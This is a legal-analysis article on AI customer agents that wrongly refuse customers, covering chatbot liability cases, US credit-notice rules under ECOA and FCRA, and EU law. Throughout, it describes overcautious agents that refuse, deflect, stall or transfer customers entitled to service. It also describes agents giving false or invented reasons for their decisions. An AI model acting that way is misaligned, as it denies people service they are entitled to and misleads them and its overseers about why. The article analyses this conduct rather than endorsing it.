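# AI agents and the unlawful refusal of customers: how to weigh wrongful denial against wrongful service

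## What counts as a refusal, and who answers for it

An AI customer agent is a language model that a company uses to serve its customers. It has tools for reading and changing the company's records, and a policy on what it may do for whom. Early service chatbots mostly answered questions. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) describes newer agents that also look up accounts, apply business rules and make changes such as refunds, cancellations and new reservations. The company that deploys the agent (the deployer) can break the law when the agent serves a customer it should have turned away, for example by sending money to a person under sanctions. The deployer can also break the law when the agent turns away a customer whom the company had to serve, or at least consider fairly.

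A woman opens a lender's chat window, mentions her income and an old missed payment, and asks whether she would qualify for a loan. The agent can answer, decline to answer, ask for more information or pass her to a member of staff. If it says yes and the lender's own criteria exclude her, she may act on a promise that the lender will not keep. If it says yes and opens a loan for someone the law bars the lender from dealing with, the lender has committed an offence. If it says no, the chat can count as a loan application under US credit law, and a polite refusal would then not meet the lender's legal obligations to her.

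None of the agent's options is neutral. Declining to discuss the matter may deter a customer who had every right to apply, even though it looks safer. Asking for more information may touch on subjects that a lender must not raise, or take so long that she gives up. Passing her to a person (escalation) works if that person exists, has authority to decide and responds in reasonable time. Otherwise, she has in effect been refused.

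### The forms a refusal takes

An explicit refusal is the easiest kind to recognise. The agent tells the customer that she does not qualify or that the company will not open the account, and she, the company and any regulator can read that statement in the log.

A soft refusal withholds the service without saying no. The agent might answer the loan question with a paragraph on the importance of good credit, recommend that she "consult a financial adviser", or send her back to the page she came from. It might also ask her a string of needless questions, which are harder to recognize because a good agent has to ask some questions. Chen and colleagues tested a design that reserves extra care for requests where the customer's instructions, the company's records and its policies conflict, such as "exchange it if the requested item is available, otherwise refund me". The agent clears up those conflicts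 with the customer and checks each change to the records before making it, but handles routine requests without these steps. In simulated retail tasks, the design made agents more reliable on the conflicted requests in all three configurations tried, but results over the full set of tasks were mixed. Returns and exchanges are very different from lending, but the work suggests a rough test for a question: could any answer to it change what the agent does next? If the customer will be denied the service whatever she answers, the question is part of a refusal.

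A delay can amount to a refusal. An agent that tells a loan applicant her request is "under review" when nobody is reviewing it has denied her the loan for as long as she waits, and an approval on Monday is too late if she needs the money by Friday.

Failed identity checks are a less obvious case of refusal, because a separate system usually runs the check and the agent only reports the result. A customer whose passport has expired, whose name has changed or whose face the camera reads badly may be stopped before her eligibility is assessed. The company may well have a duty to check who she is. But if the check fails for a genuine customer and the agent offers her no other way to prove her identity, she is denied the service just as if the agent had rejected her application.

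An AI agent can also refuse a customer by transferring her without getting her any help. It may give her a phone number that nobody answers, a form that returns her to the chatbot, or an employee who can read the file but isn't allowed to change the decision. The company may still record the transfer as a successful handover.

These forms have the same result for the customer, so a definition has to start there. Here, a wrongful refusal means denying, delaying or discouraging a customer who was legally entitled to service or to fair consideration, whatever words the agent used. A company that searches its logs for "no" will find the explicit refusals but probably miss most of the others, because those customers seem to have lost interest. Researchers have begun to measure how often models refuse softly, but the law applies regardless of what they find.

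### The two errors

Wrongful service, the opposite error, is giving a customer something the law forbids the company to give. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the law allows the service and whether the agent provides it.

| | The agent serves | The agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The law permits the service** | Correct service | Wrongful refusal, if the customer was entitled to the service or to fair consideration |
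| **The law forbids the service** | Wrongful service | Correct refusal |

The upper right cell needs its condition because a lender may lawfully turn down many people to whom it could lawfully lend, such as those who earn too little or owe too much. Those customers had a right to fair consideration, and if they got it, the refusal is sound. In the lower right cell, an agent can be right to refuse and still do it unlawfully, for instance by giving a false reason.

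Developers train general-purpose language models to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. A bad answer to such a request could do grave harm, while a needless refusal wastes a little of the user's time. A person who wanted a harmless chemistry explanation can rephrase the question or open a textbook, and has no legal claim against anyone. Developers do try to reduce needless refusals, but mostly because they make a product annoying. A model trained this way and then used to serve customers can be expected to treat refusal as harmless, and therefore to refuse whenever it finds any chance that serving someone could do harm.

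The same habit has different consequences in the lender's chat window. Suppose that the law bars the lender from serving two in every thousand customers, and that the agent, unable to identify them exactly, refuses fifty who fit the pattern, including those two. It has prevented two wrongful services and turned away forty-eight people whom the lender could lawfully have served. That would be a good trade if refusals had no consequences for the lender. But if some of the forty-eight had a right to be considered, they may have claims against the lender, and whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how large each kind of liability is and how sure the agent could have been. Even research on customer service tends to focus on milder drawbacks of caution. Chen and colleagues list computing cost, slower replies and extra turns of conversation for the customer. That list is reasonable for a shop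 handling exchanges, but a bank also has to consider its liability for wrongful refusals.

A model that misjudges a certain kind of customer also does so in every conversation, whereas a cautious human clerk who makes the same mistake affects only the customers at one desk. If the customers the model misjudges share a race, an age or a disability, its errors form a pattern that a court can examine.

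### When the company answers for its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within days, but got no refund.

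Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called the argument remarkable and rejected it. Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

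The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owe the customer a duty of care and carelessly make an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably rely on it and lose something as a result. Moffatt was promised more than the airline's policy allowed. Wrongful refusals usually err the other way, with the agent stricter than the policy, but some would still meet this test. If the lender's agent wrongly tells the woman that she cannot qualify, and she believes it and borrows elsewhere at a higher rate, she can point to an untrue statement, her reliance on it and a loss she can calculate.

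The Moffatt ruling helps most when an agent wrongly says no, and is of little help against soft refusals. An agent that changes the subject has stated nothing false, and a customer who then leaves will struggle to show what she would have received. Moffatt could show the loss as the difference between two known fares. The ruling also leaves open whether a company must serve anyone in the first place; that duty has to come from other law.

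The decision's authority is modest too. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court, but treats the decision as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also argued its case poorly. It relied on its contract terms but never filed the relevant ones, and it did not explain why it thought it was not liable for what its representatives said. A better-prepared company might get further with a clear contractual disclaimer, but seems unlikely to do so by claiming that the chatbot is a separate legal entity.

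### When the vendor answers as well

Many companies buy their agents from software vendors, so a refused customer may ask whether the vendor is also liable. The leading US case on this question is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, which employers use to collect and screen applications, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday but not the employers.

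In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination statutes did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims go ahead. Federal job discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a third party can be such an agent when employers give it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting.

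She also limited this kind of liability. If an employer sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent, because the software plays no role in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the provider of the email service used to send the rejection. By contrast, according to Mobley, Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin had also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing. She reasoned that without liability for agents, nobody would answer for the intentional discrimination in that case.

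The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these statutes, had backed Mobley. According to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, it argued that a vendor becomes an agent when an employer gives it "significant authority" to act on the employer's behalf. Lin's order also repeats the established rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating, and Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports the same warning from employment lawyers. A refused applicant may therefore be able to sue either the employer or the vendor.

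Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, since Mobley had alleged no facts showing intent. His disparate impact claim, that a neutral practice burdened a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, survived. The number of rejections helped him. One rejection by a single employer would have shown very little, but Mobley had failed to get any of more than 100 jobs at a range of employers that all used Workday's platform. Lin thought this, together with his allegations about biased training data and personality tests, was enough for the case to proceed. Companies that deploy the same vendor's customer agent would also share a platform.

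The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also let a claim proceed that the software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in a work history. The plaintiffs asked for class certification on September 14, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

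Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that both motions will be heard on March 9, 2027. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions, and no court has yet found otherwise.

In one of its newer arguments, Workday says that for most people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. A job applicant sees only the outcome and has to work out whether software produced it. A customer whom a chatbot turns away knows what she was talking to and may have the transcript, so an explicit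 refusal should be easier to trace to the agent. But a failed identity check or an endless transfer would leave her guessing about the cause, much as the applicants are.

The 2024 order gives vendors of customer agents a strong hint about their own liability, but it doesn't settle the question. Lin was deciding whether allegations, taken as true, could support a claim under employment statutes that include the words "any agent". Laws on lending, banking and access for disabled people have their own definitions of who must comply. Still, her question about function is easy to apply to customer agents. A vendor whose chat tool passes on a decision made by the lender's credit staff looks like the email provider, while one whose agent decides which visitors reach an application form looks much more like Workday.

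The responsibility of the underlying language model's developer is harder to determine. Suppose a lender rents a general-purpose model and never tells it to avoid questions about eligibility, but the model avoids them anyway because of caution it learned in training. The lender delegated the conversation, but it is not obvious that it also delegated the decision to refuse, and the developer may never have heard of the lender's customers. In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) gives the provision's effective date as January 1, 2026. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the refused customer still has to find a law that made the refusal wrong.

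## When a chatbot's "no" becomes a denial of credit

In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan applicant must tell her why. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate on a prohibited basis, such as race, sex or religion. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B and interprets them in an official commentary. A lender that rejects an applicant in a chat for a sound reason but never tells her the reason has violated the Act, even if it hasn't discriminated against anyone.

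According to a Senate report on the 1976 amendments, Congress wanted the notices to serve two purposes. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn why they were refused could do something about it. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, quotes the report. A false reason serves neither purpose, and a language model that writes the explanation may give one.

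### When a question becomes an application

The notice duty starts with an application, which the CFPB's Regulation B defines as an oral or written request for credit that follows the procedures the lender uses for that kind of credit. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, those procedures include what the lender does in practice as well as what it announces. A lender that demands written applications but also decides on oral requests accepts both. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot regularly tells visitors that the lender would turn them down, a disclaimer above the chat window saying that the lender takes applications only through an online form won't help much.

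Official comment 2(f)-3 covers customers who only ask a question. The question becomes an application if the lender does all three of these things: evaluates information about the customer, decides to decline her request, and tells her so. The outcome depends on "how the creditor responds to the consumer", not on what she says. A customer who tells the chatbot she is only looking around can therefore become a rejected applicant. Asking outright whether one qualifies is not enough by itself to turn an inquiry into an application.

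Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that evaluates a customer's details and tells her no has denied an application. If the lender instead tells her what amount and rate she could qualify for and explains how to apply, it may still treat the exchange as an inquiry.

Companies that buy software can get this wrong on a vendor's advice. In ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2023), a bank asked about a vendor that prequalified mortgage borrowers with a "soft pull", a limited credit check. The vendor had advised that the bank could decline people verbally because a prequalification is not an application. The bank's staff disagreed, and the American Bankers Association, which publishes the journal, sided with them. The bank could approve people verbally, but it had to give written notice to everyone it declined. The vendor of a chat agent could easily make the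 same mistake.

### Adverse action and its exceptions

Regulation B requires a lender to give notice when it takes adverse action. The most familiar kind is a refusal to grant credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms the applicant requested. Such a refusal doesn't count if the lender makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, and the applicant accepts it. Adverse action also includes refusing an application for a higher credit limit, and closing an account or worsening its terms unless the lender does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class.

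Several kinds of refusal don't count as adverse action. A lender doesn't have to send a notice when it refuses a type of credit it doesn't offer, such as a boat loan. If it does make boat loans, but not over the seven years the customer wants, its refusal counts as adverse action. A lender also doesn't have to send a notice when it closes an account that is currently in default.

The exception for suspected fraud applies at the point of sale. A credit card issuer may decline a purchase without sending a notice if someone has used the card so often in a short time that it looks like fraud, if the card has expired, or if the purchase would exceed the limit. The exception covers only transactions on an existing account, so a lender that rejects a new loan application because it suspects fraud must still send the applicant a notice with the true reason. This holds even though a bank must also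 keep any suspicious activity report secret. The compliance company Asurity describes a settlement with a lender whose internal messages showed staff inventing other reasons when they declined applicants for suspected credit abuse.

Another exception covers refusals "because applicable law prohibits the creditor from extending the credit". In the earlier example, an agent refuses fifty customers to catch two whom the lender may not serve. If all fifty had applied for loans, the lender would owe those two no ECOA notice. The exception doesn't seem to cover the other forty-eight, because the law never prohibited lending to them, so each should receive a notice with the real reason. The lender might reply that it could not lawfully lend until it had cleared the suspected match, but that argument is much weaker after three months of checking than after a day.

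### What the notice has to contain

A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally collects and considers for that kind of loan, and the lender must be reasonably diligent in collecting it. The lender also has 30 days to give notice after taking adverse action on an incomplete application or an existing account. If the applicant does not accept a counteroffer, the lender has 90 days from the counteroffer to send a notice of denial, but it doesn't need to send a second notice if it combined the two.

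For consumer loans, the notice must be in writing. Lenders can deliver it electronically to customers who have given the consent federal law requires for electronic documents, but a chat message that only says "no" would lack most of the required contents. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender to state what action it took, give its name and address, name the federal agency that supervises it and summarise the ban on discrimination. The lender must also give its specific reasons, or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days and will receive them within 30 days of asking. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all this orally, and lighter rules apply to loans for larger businesses.

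The lender has to give the principal reasons for its decision. Regulation B explicitly rules out answering that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or policies, or that she did not reach the required score. In some sense, every rejected applicant has failed to meet the lender's standards, so these answers contain no information about her in particular. With only these answers, she can't tell whether the lender relied on a mistake in her file, and nobody can tell whether it treated her like other applicants.

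Acceptable reasons can be very short. The sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include "Length of employment", "Unable to verify income" and "Bankruptcy". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If one fact triggers an automatic denial, the lender must disclose that fact. An agent that writes, "Unfortunately, based on our lending criteria, we are unable to offer you a loan at this time," is courteous but gives one of the two answers that the rule excludes.

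### Three replies to one customer

Suppose the woman in the chat earns $52,000 a year, wants to borrow $8,000 and went bankrupt five years ago. She tells the agent this and asks whether she would qualify.

The agent could reply that the lender looks at income, existing debts and credit history and would need all her details before deciding, and offer to send her an application form. The lender would then owe her no notice, because the exchange closely follows one of the commentary's examples of an inquiry, in which a man states his income, asks whether he qualifies for a loan on vacant land and gets the same kind of answer from an employee.

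The position is less clear if the agent says that the lender never lends to anyone who went bankrupt in the past seven years. That is only a general policy, but she has just said that she went bankrupt five years ago, so she now knows that she doesn't qualify. The commentary allows a lender to explain its basic policies "without telling the consumer whether she qualifies", and this reply arguably tells her. A lender could publish the same rule on its website, but an agent that picks out the one rule that excludes her, right after hearing her history, looks much more as though it has evaluated her.

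The agent could also reply that the lender would not approve her because of the bankruptcy. The commentary's example of a denial is almost identical. The lender now has 30 days to send her a written notice that gives bankruptcy as the reason, but if she has been chatting anonymously, it doesn't know where to send the notice. When a lender denies an application made by telephone, it must ask for the applicant's name and address, and it has no further duty to notify an applicant who won't give them. The commentary has no equivalent for chat, but an agent that asks for the same details before she leaves would be following the closest available rule. The lender should also keep the transcript, since Consumer Compliance Outlook gives the general retention period for consumer credit applications as 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant.

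The agent may be wrong about the bankruptcy. Perhaps the lender ignores bankruptcies more than four years old, and the model has repeated something common in its training data. The lender then never intended to decline her, but its agent told her that it would. Regulation B excuses some notice failures that result from an "inadvertent error", which includes an electronic error that occurs despite the procedures the lender maintains to prevent it. It is unsettled whether a language model's invented policy counts as such an error. The defence would be easier to believe for one reply than for hundreds that the lender could have found in its own logs. In either case, the lender should promptly write to her, correct the statement and invite her to apply.

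Alternatively, the agent could ask for her last two pay slips. If she has not applied and the agent is only gathering details for an estimate, the exchange is still an inquiry. But if the lender takes applications by chat and she has made one, her application is incomplete. The lender then has 30 days either to decide and notify her, or to send a written notice that names the missing information, sets a reasonable deadline and warns that it will not consider the application further without it. The agent may ask informally first, but if she doesn't supply the pay slips, the lender must still send a written notice within the 30 days. If she supplies them by the deadline, the lender must decide.

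| The agent's reply | Legal position | What the notice rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Explains general criteria and offers an application form | Inquiry | Nothing |
| Tells her that the lender would not approve her because of her bankruptcy | Denial of an application | Written notice within 30 days, with the specific reason |
| Asks for pay slips that the lender needs for its decision | Incomplete application, if she has applied | A decision, or a written request with a deadline, within 30 days |

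A lender that has enough information to decide and turns an applicant down may not give "incomplete application" as the reason. If it has already decided to refuse her because of a bankruptcy but closes the file citing missing pay slips, its stated reason is false.

### Evasive answers

Comment 2(f)-3 leaves lenders an obvious way to avoid sending notices, because an inquiry does not become an application if the agent never communicates a decision to decline. A developer could nearly eliminate denials in the chat by instructing the model to avoid all statements about eligibility. The lender would have less paperwork, but customers would not be told the reasons or the name of the supervising agency, and often would not know they had been turned away.

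Declining to predict a credit decision can be reasonable. The employee in the commentary's example declines, but he also explains what the lender would consider and offers an application form. An agent that stops after "I can't discuss eligibility" has probably complied with the notice rules too, but it hasn't told the customer how to proceed. The commentary encourages but does not require lenders to give consumers information about loan terms.

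Evasion no longer works once the customer has applied, because the 30-day deadline runs from the date the lender receives her completed application, whatever the agent says in the meantime. An agent that keeps putting her off will make the lender miss the deadline, and if it makes false statements to do so, she may also have a claim for misrepresentation, as Moffatt did in Canada.

The case is harder if the agent checks her record, marks her as ineligible without telling her, and replies with an article on building good credit. The lender has evaluated her and decided to decline, but it could argue that it never communicated the decision. She could respond that she understood the message and that comment 2(f)-3 does not require any particular wording. The log of the check would help her, because it would show that the agent had reached a conclusion before it sent the article. If the agent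 treats mostly customers of one race or sex this way, the lender also risks breaking the ban on discouraging applicants on a prohibited basis, which covers people who have not yet applied.

### Notices about consumer reports, including for bank accounts

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates companies that compile reports on consumers and the businesses that use them, requires a separate notice. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the FCRA notice alerts a consumer that a decision was based on negative information, while the ECOA notice explains the decision and guards against discrimination. A lender that rejects the woman because of delinquent debts in her credit report has to give her both notices.

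The U.S. Code (*§ 1681m*, 2022) requires "any person" who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report to tell the consumer about the action and supply contact details for the agency that provided the report. That person must also tell her that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it, that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days, and that she can dispute errors in it. If the decision relied on a credit score, that person must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Those factors describe the score and may differ from the lender's reasons, so disclosing them does not satisfy ECOA.

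The FCRA covers bank accounts too. An ordinary deposit account is not credit, so ECOA's notice rules don't apply when a bank refuses to open one. But many banks check applicants with specialist agencies that record overdrafts and accounts closed for misuse. If a report from one of these agencies contributes to the refusal, the bank must give the applicant an FCRA notice. An agent that writes "we can't open an account for you right now" and ends the chat has left out this notice, which the applicant needs because a mistaken entry at one agency can lead several banks to refuse her.

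A less familiar part of the same section may apply to agents that can search the web. When a lender denies consumer credit because of outside information that did not come from a reporting agency, and the information bears on matters such as the applicant's character or reputation, the lender must tell the applicant that she can ask in writing what kind of information it was. A conventional loan system uses a fixed list of sources, but an agent that looks up an applicant's employer on its own may use a source that the lender's standard notice doesn't mention.

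### What a missing notice costs

ECOA (*Equal Credit Opportunity*, 2021) lets an applicant sue within five years for her actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. A lender that loses also pays her costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. Her actual losses may be small if the lender would have rejected her anyway, since the missing notice deprived her only of the chance to correct an error sooner or improve her record. The punitive damages and fees still make such a case worth bringing.

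In a class action, punitive damages for the whole class may not exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Suppose an agent turns away 1,000 applicants without notices and the lender is worth $20 million. The cap is then $200,000, or $200 per person, whereas 1,000 separate claims could in theory reach $10 million. Courts would be unlikely to award the maximum every time. They have to consider how often and how persistently the lender broke the rules, how many people it affected, what resources it has and whether it acted on purpose. If an agent makes the same mistake in every chat, the frequency and the number of people affected count against the lender, even if nobody intended the mistake.

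The Act also protects lenders that follow the CFPB's official interpretations in good faith, even if the agency later changes them. A lender is therefore in a stronger legal position if its agent's answers stay close to the commentary's examples of inquiries than if the agent improvises. But these damages are available only to an "aggrieved applicant". A customer whom the agent deflected before she became an applicant would struggle to claim them for a missing notice, so deflecting customers exposes the lender to even less liability.

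Most courts do not let consumers sue over FCRA's adverse action notice. The Act generally lets consumers recover their actual losses for negligent violations, and either those losses or between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages, for wilful ones. But a 2003 amendment provides that these damages provisions "shall not apply to any failure by any person to comply with this section", and leaves enforcement to government agencies. Congress placed that sentence in a subsection about a different notice, so a consumer can argue that it bars suits only under that subsection. A federal court in Virginia accepted this argument in *Barnette*, but most judges have read "section" literally. *Pearson v. Security Finance Corporation* lists several such decisions, including one by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit in 2006, and the law firm Severson quotes a 2011 ruling that "[v]ery few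 courts" had followed *Barnette*. Users of reports also escape liability if they can show that they had reasonable procedures for complying. For a bank that refuses deposit accounts by chatbot, the legal risk from a missing notice therefore comes mainly from regulators.

### Giving true reasons when a language model decided

The commentary requires the reasons in an ECOA notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a traditional scoring system can calculate those reasons from the same points that produced the decision. Each factor earns the applicant some points, and the commentary accepts a method that compares her points with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For example, she might get 8 points for her repayment record, against an average of 30, and 20 for income, against an average of 26. She falls 22 points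 short on repayment and 6 on income, so the notice lists her repayment record first.

A language model has no such table of points. It generates its reply from the whole conversation. If someone then asks why it declined the applicant, it generates an explanation in the same way, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what drove the decision. The model may write "insufficient income" because that is a common reason for rejecting loans, when a gap in her employment or even her spelling led to the refusal. A notice that repeats the explanation would then give her a false reason, even though it is specific and plausible.

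Regulation B's categories don't fit this case well. A scoring system counts as statistically sound only if it is based on data about borrowers who did and did not prove creditworthy, and the lender revalidates it periodically. Any other system is "judgmental." A general-purpose model that decides from a chat would probably be judgmental, but the commentary ties the reasons for a denial under such a system to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, and here no person makes the decision. The general requirement that the stated reasons be accurate still applies.

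A lender can test an explanation by changing one fact and running the decision again. If the model declines her in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 20 of 100 with the bankruptcy removed from her record, the bankruptcy clearly matters. If correcting her spelling reduces the refusals from 90 to 85, the difference could easily be chance, and the lender would need many more runs to find out. But when either the bankruptcy or the missed payment would be enough for a refusal, removing only one changes nothing, even though both may have contributed. The lender also can test only the factors it thinks of. Even so, this test is better evidence than the model's own account.

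It would be simpler to keep the model out of the decision. A scoring system or a loan officer could decide and record the reasons, and the agent could pass them on in fixed wording. But this only works if the agent lets people apply. An agent that talks visitors out of applying has made a decision that bypasses the scoring system, and the lender will have no recorded reason for it.

### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance on AI

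*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) considered lenders whose "black-box" models make it hard to identify the reasons for a denial. It concluded that lenders may not use such a model if they can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own technology is no defence. A footnote noted that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate the model, so lenders have to be able to check that the approximation is accurate. The same objection applies to a language model's account of its own decision.

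*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (CFPB, 2023) addressed lenders that pick the closest reason on the sample form. The CFPB wrote that if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts income. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should name the type of shop or goods.

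Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents through its official notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025). According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal is not necessarily final, and the review of the documents continues.

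The withdrawal did not repeal the duty to give true reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal left the statutes, regulations and official commentary unchanged, and that the CFPB did not criticise the content of any particular document. NCLC represents consumers' interests and wants their lawyers to keep using the circulars' arguments, but the rules confirm its point. ECOA requires specific reasons. The commentary requires them to be accurate and forbids a lender to leave out a principal one, and the appendix of sample forms forbids ticking the closest reason when it isn't the real one. One of those forms gives "Type of occupation" as a sample reason, which supports the circular's example about professions. The CFPB amended Regulation B's discrimination rules in 2026, but comment 2(f)-3 and the notice rules are still in place.

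Lenders no longer have an official statement that applies those rules to AI, and they face a less active federal enforcer. The CFPB announced that it would not prioritise enforcement of the withdrawn guidance. Applicants can still sue under ECOA, and a judge may or may not find the circulars' reasoning persuasive.

### How European rules differ

European law puts more weight on the customer's access to a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the customer can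 demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on a score that someone else calculated. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A customer agent's labelling of applicants as likely or unlikely to qualify could similarly count as an automated decision if staff nearly always follow the labels.

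The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further for the loans it covers, which do not include mortgages. Member states had to apply it from November 20, 2026. Whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, even if a person also takes part, the customer can ask for human intervention and is entitled to a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her own view and a review of the decision. A lender that rejects her must inform her without delay and tell her about these rights where they apply. An American applicant gets the reasons for a denial without having to prove that a machine was involved, but ECOA gives her no right to have a person review her case.

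The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. It requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. An agent that only explains a lender's criteria would probably not be high-risk, but one that predicts whether a particular customer would get a loan might be. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

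## Which customers are refused: discrimination law after the 2026 changes

A lender can send every rejected applicant an accurate notice and still break the law, because ECOA also forbids it to reject people on a prohibited basis. A single notice rarely reveals that kind of discrimination. A woman who reads that her income is too low has no reason to suspect it until someone finds that the agent approves men with the same income.

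Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, if a lender instructs its agent to ask customers with Nigerian-sounding names for extra documents, it treats customers with identical finances differently because of their presumed national origin. A claimant has to prove that presumed origin was the reason, using the lender's instructions, its internal messages or comparisons between customers so similar that nothing else explains the difference.

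Derek Mobley's surviving claim against Workday rests on disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. An agent that refuses everyone who lives on part-time wages applies one rule to all customers, but it will refuse women more often because more women work part-time. Until July 2026, Regulation B allowed a lender to defend such a rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The defence failed if a rule with less unequal effects could reasonably meet that need equally well.

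The third theory, discouragement, protects people who may never apply. Suppose a man tells the agent that he is retired, and it replies that he shouldn't bother applying. He leaves, so the lender has no application to reject. The commentary to Regulation B gives almost exactly this remark as an example of unlawful discouragement, as it did before 2026.

### What the April 2026 rule changed

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and in force since July 21, removed disparate impact from the regulation and narrowed the ban on discouragement. It also restricted programmes in which for-profit lenders reserve credit for disadvantaged groups. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most opposing the proposal, and adopted it unchanged.

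Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". The new text states that the Act does not provide for this test. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The agent that refuses part-time workers would therefore comply, unless the lender chose the criterion to keep women out.

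The CFPB bases this change on the wording of the statute. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives, and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Court found such language in the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, but ECOA has no comparable phrase.

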